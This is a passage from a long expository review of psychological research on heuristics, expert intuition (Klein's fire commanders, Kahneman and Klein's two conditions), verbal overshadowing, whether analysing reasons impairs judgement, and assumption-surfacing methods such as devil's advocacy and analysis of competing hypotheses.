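The success of these heuristics favours short explicit reasoning over long explicit reasoning when data are scarce. It doesn't vindicate gut feeling, as popular accounts sometimes claim, because the heuristics tested were written rules. In the 20-data-set comparison, a computer worked out the validity of every cue, ranked the cues and applied take-the-best in the same way each time. Anyone could inspect the ranking and repeat the calculation. A person who makes a snap judgement from one striking fact may have picked a poor cue, or a different cue each time, so we can't infer from the 71% score how well that person would do.

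In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 1996 contest, simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about German cities answered about 858 million questions in total. For the contest, they assumed, without testing it, that real people reason in this way, and asked how accurate the reasoning would be.

There is some evidence from real people about recognition, which is closer to a gut feeling. The original version of take-the-best first checks whether a person has heard of only one of the two cities, and if so, it picks that one as the larger. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago students, the cities that the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them would recognise just one city in about half of all pairs, and would be right in 80% of those. In the other pairs they would have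 to guess and would be right half the time, which makes about 65% overall. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them can only guess, and gets 50%.

Real students showed a small effect of this kind. American students were slightly better at comparing German cities than American ones, and German students were slightly better with American cities. Recognition also predicted the results of 2003 and 2005 Wimbledon tennis matches at least as well as the official rankings did, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton. But recognition helps only when people tend to hear more about the options that score higher on what they are predicting. It would be a poor guide to which of two cities has cleaner air, for example.

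## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Fire commanders, nurses and chess players rely on recognition, but unlike recognising a city's name, recognising a whole situation as they do takes expertise. They often act before they could explain why. Kahneman and Klein came from different research traditions but eventually agreed on the conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. It can be hard to tell whether a particular expert meets those conditions.

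### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 Klein's research company began a study for the US Army of how people make life-and-death decisions within seconds. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience. The researchers expected commanders under pressure to compare only two options instead of a full list, which they considered a radical hypothesis. But the officers said that they had mostly not compared options at all, and that they did not feel they had been making decisions.

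Each interview lasted about two hours and covered a difficult incident, usually from the past year. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and looked for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. If officers couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested one themselves. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. In 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. In 18 the officer compared options, and in 11 the officer had to invent a course of action. By the officers' estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

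From these accounts the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind, and so knows what to aim for, which signs to watch and what should happen next.
2. One action comes to mind, usually the typical response to that kind of situation.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out here.
4. If it seems to work, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or, failing that, goes on to the next action that comes to mind.

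Experts sometimes skip the third step, imagining the action, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*. When they do imagine it, they run through it quickly and don't list its pros and cons.

One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawbacks. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for a slender woman without a firefighter's coat, and she slipped through it,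 but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better. The method always gave him something to try, but it led him to stop at the first option that looked workable.

Recognition can also warn a commander that something is wrong. Another officer took his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below them. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, sound and effect of the water did not match the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

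When a huge fire broke out at an oil pumping station, the local fire chiefs had no familiar pattern to draw on. They argued over options for two days and took a third day off to plan. Finally they called in consultants who had fought fires of that size, and the consultants saw at once what to do.

### What the interviews cannot show

The researchers studied how the commanders made decisions. They found some errors of judgement but did not measure how accurate the decisions were overall, and nobody knows how a slower or more formal method would have worked at the same fires.

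The interviews may also be inaccurate about how the commanders thought. A commander who briefly considers an option and drops it may not remember doing so a year later. The researchers had to infer many of the decision points, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. They did try to avoid leading the commanders toward their own theory by asking first about comparisons between options, and the commanders firmly denied making any. Klein and colleagues say the interviews suggested the model but are not firm evidence for it.

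The two traditions also mean different things by "expert". Klein's colleagues usually go by reputation, so they count a fire captain as an expert if other firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under that captain. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare the professional's performance with that of the best available formula, and a professional with a strong reputation could easily do worse than the formula.

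### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for points on which they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that they had found surprisingly few. They start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation brings a pattern back from memory, along with the answer. A small child recognizes a dog or a cat in much the same way, without being able to say how. Such recognition can be reliable only under two conditions.

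One condition for trusting an expert's intuition is that the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. There are probably some signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but probably none that a share price is about to rise, because if public information showed this, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. A good poker player, for example, learns to recognise favourable bets but still loses many of them.

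The other condition is that the person has had enough practice to learn the cues, with quick and clear feedback. A commander who has fought hundreds of house fires may have no useful intuitions about a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, even if the building gives signs before it falls. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

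People can learn valid cues without being able to name them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and compiled a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Making the cues explicit allowed other people to check and learn them. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

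The conditions help explain why formulas so often do at least as well as experts. Most of those comparisons involved weak cues, which are easier to find in a large set of records than through experience. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in which experts missed a strong cue that the formula picked up. They also expect machines to do better than people in very predictable jobs, such as driving airport trains, because people's attention lapses. So an expert's intuition is worth listening to when both conditions are met, but a formula might still do better.

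### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't reliably tell skilled intuitions from unskilled ones by how they feel. Confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, and much less on how good it is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can make someone very sure.

Kahneman had learned this in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He and another psychologist watched the candidates tackle a difficult group task and tried to pick out the leaders. Every month the officer school told them how their earlier choices had done. "Our ability to predict performance at the school was negligible," Kahneman wrote, as quoted in the Davidson Institute's *Daniel Kahneman psychologist who transformed economic thinking*. Yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate, a feeling he named the "illusion of validity".

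Experts who are skilled at one task can carry their confidence over to another where they lack skill. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper, and may have plenty of feedback confirming it, but may not notice that judging whether the company's shares are underpriced is a different task. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill and lack of skill within one profession "fractionated expertise", and think it is typical.

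Klein's experts seem less prone to this error. Engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to judge matters outside their specialities, perhaps because they soon suffer for their mistakes. So confidence may be informative in jobs where mistakes show up quickly. But a listener can't learn much from a speaker's confidence without knowing whether the speaker has such a job.

### Comparing occupations

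In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on experienced professionals and sorted occupations by how well their members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. The better performers tended to work where outcomes were predictable and feedback was good, and to judge things that didn't change while they were examining them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

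Calibration allows a closer comparison. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported on doctors' estimates of the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with coughs. Most of the patients the doctors thought very likely to have pneumonia did not have it. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient. But the comparison isn't purely of intuition, because the forecasters also had computer predictions, and the doctors may have given high estimates out of caution.

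An expert can be reliable on some questions but not others. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors do well with figures such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

In some occupations it is hard to say in advance whether the conditions hold. Philip Tetlock needed many years of research to show that political experts made no better long-term forecasts than people who simply read newspapers. His evidence shows that experience did not help these experts, but it does not rule out a weak pattern that they missed, so Kahneman and Klein go too far when they conclude that the task is impossible. Baseball scouts show that long experience in a field with valid cues does not guarantee good intuition. They had plenty of practice, and useful statistics were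 available, but they often overlooked important facts and were swayed by a player's looks. Perhaps the feedback came too late, since a young player may take years to succeed or fail.

### Teaching people a better first answer

Intuition can also change within minutes if someone explains the right answer. The best evidence comes from a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. About half of students at top American universities get the puzzle wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones.

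In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested whether an explanation helps people correct a wrong first answer or changes the first answer itself. They gave people puzzles of the same form with different objects and numbers. Participants had eight seconds to type an answer while also remembering a pattern of crosses on a grid, which left them little capacity for working it out. They then saw the puzzle again with no time limit. Between two rounds of puzzles, half the participants spent less than five minutes reading short explanations of the solution.

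In the second experiment, with 90 people, the share of correct fast answers rose from 8% to 54% among those who had read the explanations, and from 5% to 11% among the rest. After the training, people who ended up with the right answer had usually given it the first time. Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained participants took another test. Their fast answers were right 6% of the time before the training, 58% just after it, and 40% on this later test. The researchers did not retest the untrained group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have produced such a large and lasting gain.

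The training did not help with other trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. It did help with a harder version of the original puzzle with a bat and two balls, so people had not just learned to halve the first number they thought of. Boissin and colleagues argue that the participants already knew the algebra from school and only needed to see that it applied. Of the 32 trained people who got the last problem right, 22 gave a valid reason when asked to justify their answer. Many could state the steps behind their fast answers, so this was partly explicit reasoning that they had learned to do quickly.

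### Logic or familiar wording?

A few people solve the bat-and-ball puzzle quickly without training. Psychologists including Wim De Neys, one of Boissin's co-authors, think that people have "logical intuitions", an automatic sense of what follows from what. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which people judge only whether a conclusion is believable. People do this less accurately when logic and belief conflict, for example when an unbelievable conclusion follows from the premises. They seem to notice the logic without being asked to.

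Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, in *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (2022), tested whether people were responding to validity itself or to something that usually accompanies it. They added arguments that superficially resembled valid or invalid ones, but whose premises did not settle whether the conclusion was true. This resemblance interfered with judgements of belief as much as real validity did.

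Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth (2023), in *Illusory intuitive inferences*, proposed that people judge arguments by matching words. Take the argument "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. So the street is wet." The conclusion repeats part of the first sentence, so someone could accept it without following the logic. When the researchers added negations so that the wording pointed to the wrong answer, the apparent effect of logic reversed. When the wording gave no cue, the effect disappeared.

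These results are strong evidence against logical intuition in short verbal arguments, but they don't settle what happens in the bat-and-ball puzzle, where a simple halving rule cannot explain what people learned. An intuition can also be useful without tracking logic. The word-matching heuristic gives the right answer whenever the wording agrees with the logic. As with the nurses' cues, it can be trusted only while that relationship holds, and the person using it may not notice when it stops.

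### Intuition after the ratings

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Kahneman, then a young lieutenant, to design an interview for combat recruits. Interviewers had been talking freely with each recruit and forming an overall impression. Kahneman later called this method "almost useless for predicting the future success of recruits" (quoted in Business Insider). He had just read Meehl's book on formulas and experts, so he chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score each trait before moving to the next.

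The interviewers hated Kahneman's rating method, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots." Kahneman told Annie Duke, in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, that he had offered them a compromise in which they would complete the six ratings his way, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

When the army's performance records came in some months later, the new interview predicted much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes judgement predicted as well as the average of the six ratings. It also contained information the ratings lacked, so the army combined the two in its final score.

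Kahneman argues that interviewers who talk freely form an impression almost at once and spend the rest of the time justifying it. Delaying the overall judgement, he says, lets them gather more facts first and reduces the influence of the first impression on each rating. This is plausible, but the army changed several things together. It did not test interviewers who asked the same factual questions but gave their overall impression at the start, so the improvement may have come largely from the questions. Kahneman was also recalling the results nearly seventy years later, and gave Duke no figures.

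The result does not fit neatly with the two conditions, which Kahneman helped propose. Nothing in his account suggests that the interviewers had learned from how earlier recruits turned out, yet their intuition became useful once they had rated the six traits. Separate ratings may make up for some of the practice and feedback that an interviewer lacks.

Kahneman thinks scoring each trait before reaching a conclusion matters more than writing the scores down. "Being explicit is not sufficient," he told Duke, because people often know which conclusion they want and find reasons to fit it. An interviewer who has already decided that a recruit will make a good soldier can fill in six high scores afterwards that add nothing to that judgment.

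## Can explaining your reasons make your judgement worse?

The Israeli interviewers judged recruits better after they had scored six traits. But other psychologists have reported that people who worked out their reasons, or described what they had seen, judged worse than people who did neither. If that happened generally, stating assumptions would worsen people's judgement even when they did it carefully and honestly. Large experiments have since confirmed that describing a face can make it harder to recognise, but they found no support for the claim that people make complex choices better without thinking about them. Nobody seems to have tested the best-known finding, about strawberry jam, on the same scale.

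### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a *Consumer Reports* tasting, according to JoVE, which films re-creations of well-known experiments. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major.

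In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (MIT Press Reader), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report that students who had written about their studies agreed more closely with the expert tasters (a correlation of .55) than those who had analysed the jams (.11).

In a second study, 243 students judged college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

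Wilson and Schooler think that the two exercises harm judgement in different ways. People who analyse their reasons notice features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons, such as how chunky a jam is. They then base their rating on those features, even if something else had made them like the jam. People who rate every attribute see less difference between the options, presumably because every course has good and bad points.

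Agreement with experts is an odd test of taste, since a student who prefers the jam experts ranked 32nd has not made a mistake. A better test is whether people are later happy with their own choices, which Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured. Students looked at two types of poster and chose one to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose a different type from the other students, and three weeks later they were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these students' original preferences had returned by then. They expect analysis to change people's minds mainly when people know little about the options or have mixed feelings, and when they happen to think of a reason against their first reaction.

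Newell and Shanks also question the jam study because most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, and so may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. Wilson and Schooler mention in a footnote that only five people, in an early version, wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and that they agreed with the experts more closely. If the delay caused the others' weaker agreement, the study shows a problem with memory rather than with giving reasons.

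The proposed mechanism also assumes that people often don't know why they like things. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations for homes were still .75 and .82. Other people who saw all the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, so participants were not just inferring their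 reasons from their choices.

These results challenge the idea that people generally don't know their own reasons. They don't refute Wilson and Schooler's explanation, because the homes came with labelled attributes and the jams did not. Someone explaining a choice of home can name a listed attribute, such as the size of the kitchen, but someone explaining a preference for a jam has to find words for its taste.

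The course study seems to conflict with the success of Kahneman's trait ratings in the army. One likely reason is that his interviewers learned new facts about each recruit by asking questions, while the students learned nothing new about the courses by rating each attribute.

### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. People watched a video of a bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half then described the robber in writing, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. Finally, everyone tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

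Later studies usually found a smaller effect. A meta-analysis in 2001 found an average of about 12 points, and in 2012 a critic pointed out that the studies had produced suspiciously many significant results for their small size. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories (*Registered replication report*, 2014), using the original video and photographs, which Schooler supplied. Each laboratory had to register its plans before collecting data.

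The organisers meant to copy the order of tasks in the main 1990 experiment, but their instructions had people describe the robber immediately after the video and then spend 20 minutes on a crossword. One of the laboratories noticed the mistake, and before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run a second round in the intended order.

| Order of tasks after the video | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
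|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 20-minute puzzle, photographs | 31 | −4 points | −7 to −1 |
| 20-minute puzzle, description, photographs | 22 | −16 points | −20 to −12 |

In the second round, all 22 laboratories found that describing the robber made people worse at identifying him. In the first round, no single laboratory had enough participants to detect the effect, so someone who counted how many laboratories detected it would have wrongly concluded that it did not exist.

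In the second round, people waited longer before describing the robber and saw the photographs sooner afterwards, so we can't tell which change matters. If the harm comes from having just written a description, it matters little to the police, because witnesses usually see a lineup long after giving theirs. If it comes from describing a memory that has already faded, it could affect most witnesses, since few describe a criminal immediately after the crime.

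The experiment also doesn't show whether people remembered the face less well or just became more cautious. Among those who failed to pick the robber, the people who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't there, and less likely to pick someone else. He was always there, so caution could only lower their scores. In a real lineup, where the suspect may be innocent, the same caution could prevent a wrongful accusation.

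Brent Wilson, Travis Seale-Carlisle and Laura Mickes addressed this in 2018 by adding lineups without the culprit. People who described the face after a 20-minute delay became worse at telling the culprit from innocent people, but those who described it immediately did not. So the large effect in the second round probably reflects worse recognition, while the small one in the first may mostly reflect caution.

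### Choosing a car while doing a puzzle

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that people make complex choices better if they don't consciously think about them. In the standard experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, one feature at a time, such as "Nabusi has good mileage". One group then thinks about the choice for a few minutes, while the other spends the same time on an unrelated puzzle. Then everyone picks a car. In one of the 2006 experiments, 60% of the distracted group chose the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of the group that had thought about the choice, the same as guessing would produce. Dijksterhuis proposed that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, while unconscious thought can weigh many more and continues during the puzzle.

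Each group had only about 20 people, so the result amounts to roughly 12 good choices against five. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, tried a similar experiment on 98 Australian students and did not find a clear benefit from distraction. He then combined the results of 17 experiments and found little evidence of one. In 2011 Dijksterhuis and other supporters of the theory published their own meta-analysis, which covered more studies and found a modest advantage. They argued that the failures came from unsuitable conditions, and that distraction helps more if, for example, the puzzle is a word search rather than a set of anagrams.

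In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) designed an experiment to meet all the conditions that the supporters had recommended. The 399 participants, all psychology students in Amsterdam, chose once between cars and once between apartments. They made one choice after thinking about it and the other after three minutes of word search. Each option had 12 features, each shown for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine good features, the worst had three, and the two in between had six.

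The students chose the best option 58% of the time after thinking and 62% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. If we count only the first choice each student made, the figures are 55.6% and 55.2%. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated that the data were about eight times as probable if there was no effect as they were if the supporters' prediction was right.

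Nieuwenstein and colleagues then collected 61 comparisons, including their own. Distraction did significantly better in 12 and thinking in four, while the other 45 showed no significant difference. The average favoured distraction by 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour all came from small studies. A small study that finds a surprising benefit is easier to publish than one that finds no effect or finds that thinking helps. When they used a standard method to estimate and add the missing studies, the advantage fell to 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. That correction depends on guesses about unpublished work, so the large experiment is stronger evidence.

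These findings don't show that thinking about a choice is useless. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most people decide while reading about the options, so neither thinking afterwards nor doing the puzzle changes much. Students who could think for as long as they wanted took only 23 seconds on average.

The thinkers also had to work from memory. Newell and Shanks point out that the experimenters showed the features one at a time and did not let anyone look back, although a table would have made the cars easy to compare. Someone buying a real car can write the features down. The experiments therefore compare distraction with an unusually difficult kind of deliberation, and even then distraction has no reliable advantage.

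The "best" car was also just the one with the most good features, so enough cupholders could count as much as low fuel consumption. In later studies, including one by Newell, researchers asked people how important each feature was to them. Most people chose the car their own ratings favoured, whether they had thought about it, done a puzzle or answered immediately.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

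Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Someone who thinks aloud while adding 47 and 38 might say "fifteen, carry the one". These words were already in the person's mind, so saying them should take extra time but not change the answer. Someone who has to explain each step must also say why it is right, which they might not otherwise have considered.

In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best compared people who spoke while working on a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of −.03), even when they allowed for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Speaking in any of these ways tended to slow people down.

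In the two studies in *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people answered trick questions that require no mathematics. Again, those who thought aloud did about as well as those who did not.

The benefit from explaining is compatible with the jam study because the tasks differ. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith reported an early example of the benefit in 1962, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Boys who had to give a reason for every move later solved a harder version with far fewer unnecessary moves than boys who worked silently. The puzzle has a pattern that people can put into words, and having to give reasons makes them look for it. The reason a jam tastes good is harder to put into words, so a person could search just as hard and find only that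 it is chunky.

Research on learning supports the same idea. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues found that students who learned physics well from worked examples explained more of the steps to themselves than weaker students did. But good students could simply have had more to say, so in 1994 Chi's group ran an experiment. They asked 14 pupils to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the text twice. The pupils who explained gained more understanding. The study was very small, but later experiments have often found benefits too. Prompted explanations may still help less than spontaneous ones, because students who explain without being asked probably do so when something doesn't make sense.

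Chi's pupils could also check each explanation against the next sentence and revise it if the two didn't fit. The jam tasters had no similar way to find out that they had picked the wrong reason.

Explaining can also interfere with learning. Joseph Jay Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort items into categories and asked some of them to explain why each item belonged where it did. Their 2013 paper reports that explaining made learning harder when the categories followed a pattern with exceptions. People who have to explain look for a general rule, and once they find one that mostly works, they tend to apply it to the exceptions too.

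### Which tasks suffer

In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that thinking about reasons made people's judgements worse on a task the researchers classed as intuitive and better on one they classed as analytic. They measured the quality of the judgements objectively, so the harm was not just disagreement with experts about taste. Finding both effects in one study also makes it less likely that the jam and Tower of Hanoi studies had different results only because their researchers worked in different ways.

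But "intuitive" and "analytic" are useful labels only if people can apply them before they know the result. A more practical question is whether the person can put into words what the right answer depends on. Very few people can do this for a face. A small experiment on wine by Joseph Melcher and Schooler (1996) suggests that this ability depends on the person as well as the task. People who often drank wine but had no training could taste more than they could describe, and they became worse at recognising a wine after describing it. Trained experts, who had learned words for what they tasted, did not become worse.

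Sometimes explaining has almost no effect. In the experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), people who had to justify how they reached their judgements were as accurate as others and used the same strategies. They were less confident, but only when they had to give a justification.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested AI language models on six kinds of task that people do worse when they deliberate. Writing out their reasoning made the models significantly worse at three of them, including recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions. Later tests also show that the effect depends on the task. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 law school admission questions from 95.5% to 98.8% (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, 2026), but in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests simple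 operations on letters, it lowered one model's accuracy and made no difference to another's.

Among the harmful effects in people, only verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise, has been confirmed in a large replication. The effect is substantial when people describe the face some time after seeing it and take the recognition test immediately afterwards. The advantage of unconscious thought has not replicated. Analysing reasons plausibly harms judgement in matters of taste, especially among people who lack the vocabulary, but the evidence comes from a few fairly small studies, and two of the main ones share an author. The same caution applies to the evidence that explaining does harm when categories have exceptions.

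These findings give the doctor in the mammogram example little reason to avoid writing down the three figures, because the information is already numerical and anyone can state the steps of the calculation. Radiologists reading the image are more like witnesses at a lineup, and might judge it less well if they described it before deciding what it showed. Training may protect them, as it seems to protect wine experts, but they could also record their first judgement before explaining it. Their colleagues could then examine the reasons and still have the original judgement.

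## Do methods for bringing out assumptions improve analysis and forecasts?

People who explain a judgement usually describe what they already have in mind, so their explanation can leave out assumptions they never noticed. Since the late 1960s, management researchers, psychologists and intelligence officers have designed procedures for finding such assumptions, or for making people reason in stated steps. Researchers have tested several of these by comparing people who used them with people who did not. A few made people's answers somewhat better, while others changed what people wrote down without making them right more often.

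### Arguing from opposite assumptions

Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing for organisations whose managers disagree about a plan. It has five steps:

1. Managers who favour the same plan form a group, so that the groups differ from each other as much as possible.
2. Each group lists the people who could make its plan succeed or fail, such as customers and rivals, and works out what it has to assume about each of them for the plan to be right.
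3. The group rates each assumption by how much the plan depends on it and how certain it is.
4. The groups meet, present the assumptions that are both important and uncertain, and attack each other's.
5. Together they try to agree on a revised list and a plan that fits it. If they can't, they decide what information would settle the matter.

In the second step the managers reason backwards from the plan, so they don't have to remember what they took for granted. In Ennis's terms, they look for needed assumptions, which they can find even if nobody had them in mind. In one of Mitroff's cases, managers at a drug company disagreed about whether to raise or cut the price of a drug that faced cheap competition. The two plans turned out to depend on opposite assumptions about whether doctors cared about price when they prescribed. The company could investigate that question, but the case doesn't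 show what the managers would have decided without the procedure.

Controlled experiments have mostly tested the debate, in two forms. In dialectical inquiry, one side presents a plan and its assumptions, and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan and its assumptions but doesn't have to propose anything better.

In many early experiments, participants read advice instead of debating. They first practised predicting a number from several clues. Some then read only an expert's recommendation, while others also read a critique or a counter-plan. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of presentation affected the results, and doubted whether such experiments had tested the two methods properly.

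Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory research in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had done better in past research than relying on an expert without any opposing argument. But a second opinion might have helped participants who read only one recommendation, even if it never mentioned an assumption.

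In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy with groups that discussed a business case until they reached a consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both kinds of structured argument more highly than those from consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner followed middle managers who used the methods repeatedly, and structured argument again led to better decisions.

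The method that produced the best analysis also produced the least agreement, which matters more in a company than in a laboratory because managers have to carry out the decision together. De Dreu and Weingart found in a meta-analysis that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied, though poor performance may also lead teams to argue more.

The benefit may also come from hearing real disagreement, however it arises. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when members had disagreed before the discussion began. A group that already contains a dissenter may gain less from appointing someone to dissent.

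### Finding the one false assumption

When solving a puzzle depends on spotting a single false assumption, researchers can see whether people spot it. Ahmed and Patrick (2006) used two such puzzles in *Making Implicit Assumptions Explicit in Verbal Insight Problem Solving*. In one, a man with perfect eyesight walks several miles across crowded London on a bright afternoon without seeing anyone or being seen. In the other, the crew of an undamaged wartime bomber open the bomb doors and release the bombs, but the bombs do not fall. The solutions are that the man was walking through the sewers and the plane was flying upside down.

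Twelve students tried both puzzles while thinking aloud. Five solved the first and one solved the second. Together they proposed 75 wrong explanations, and every one kept the false assumption that the man was above ground or that the plane was the right way up. They suggested, for example, that the man had kept to back alleys.

Ahmed and Patrick then trained 24 other students to compare their own interpretation of a puzzle with its exact wording. In one practice puzzle, two professional golfers had each scored 30 in a game, then one added 10 to his score, hit a good shot and won. The answer is that they were playing tennis. A reader who writes down "two friends were playing golf" can check the text and find that it mentions neither friendship nor a game of golf. The students first found such mismatches in interpretations that the researchers supplied, then in their own, and finally solved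 a puzzle without prompting.

Half of the trained students could take notes during the test. On the bomber puzzle, those with notes did significantly better than the untrained students, and their wrong explanations fell from 42 to 12. Trained students without notes did no better than untrained ones. On the London puzzle, only the trained students without notes did significantly better. Ahmed and Patrick suggest that notes help more with a puzzle that seems technical, but with 12 students in each group, chance may explain much of this pattern.

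The training may have worked better than the warnings in the Adelaide experiments, which told people to watch for false assumptions and did not help, because it was more specific. But the untrained students came from an earlier experiment and had no practice with trick questions, so practice alone might explain some of the improvement. Puzzles also make the search for false assumptions unusually easy, since the solver knows that something is wrong and has a complete text to check. An analyst trying to work out a foreign government's plans has neither advantage.

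### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a procedure that Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, the analyst:

1. lists all the plausible hypotheses and the relevant evidence;
2. draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis;
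3. removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well;
4. prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and ignores how much there is in its favour;
5. checks how far the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items;
6. names future events that would confirm or undermine it.

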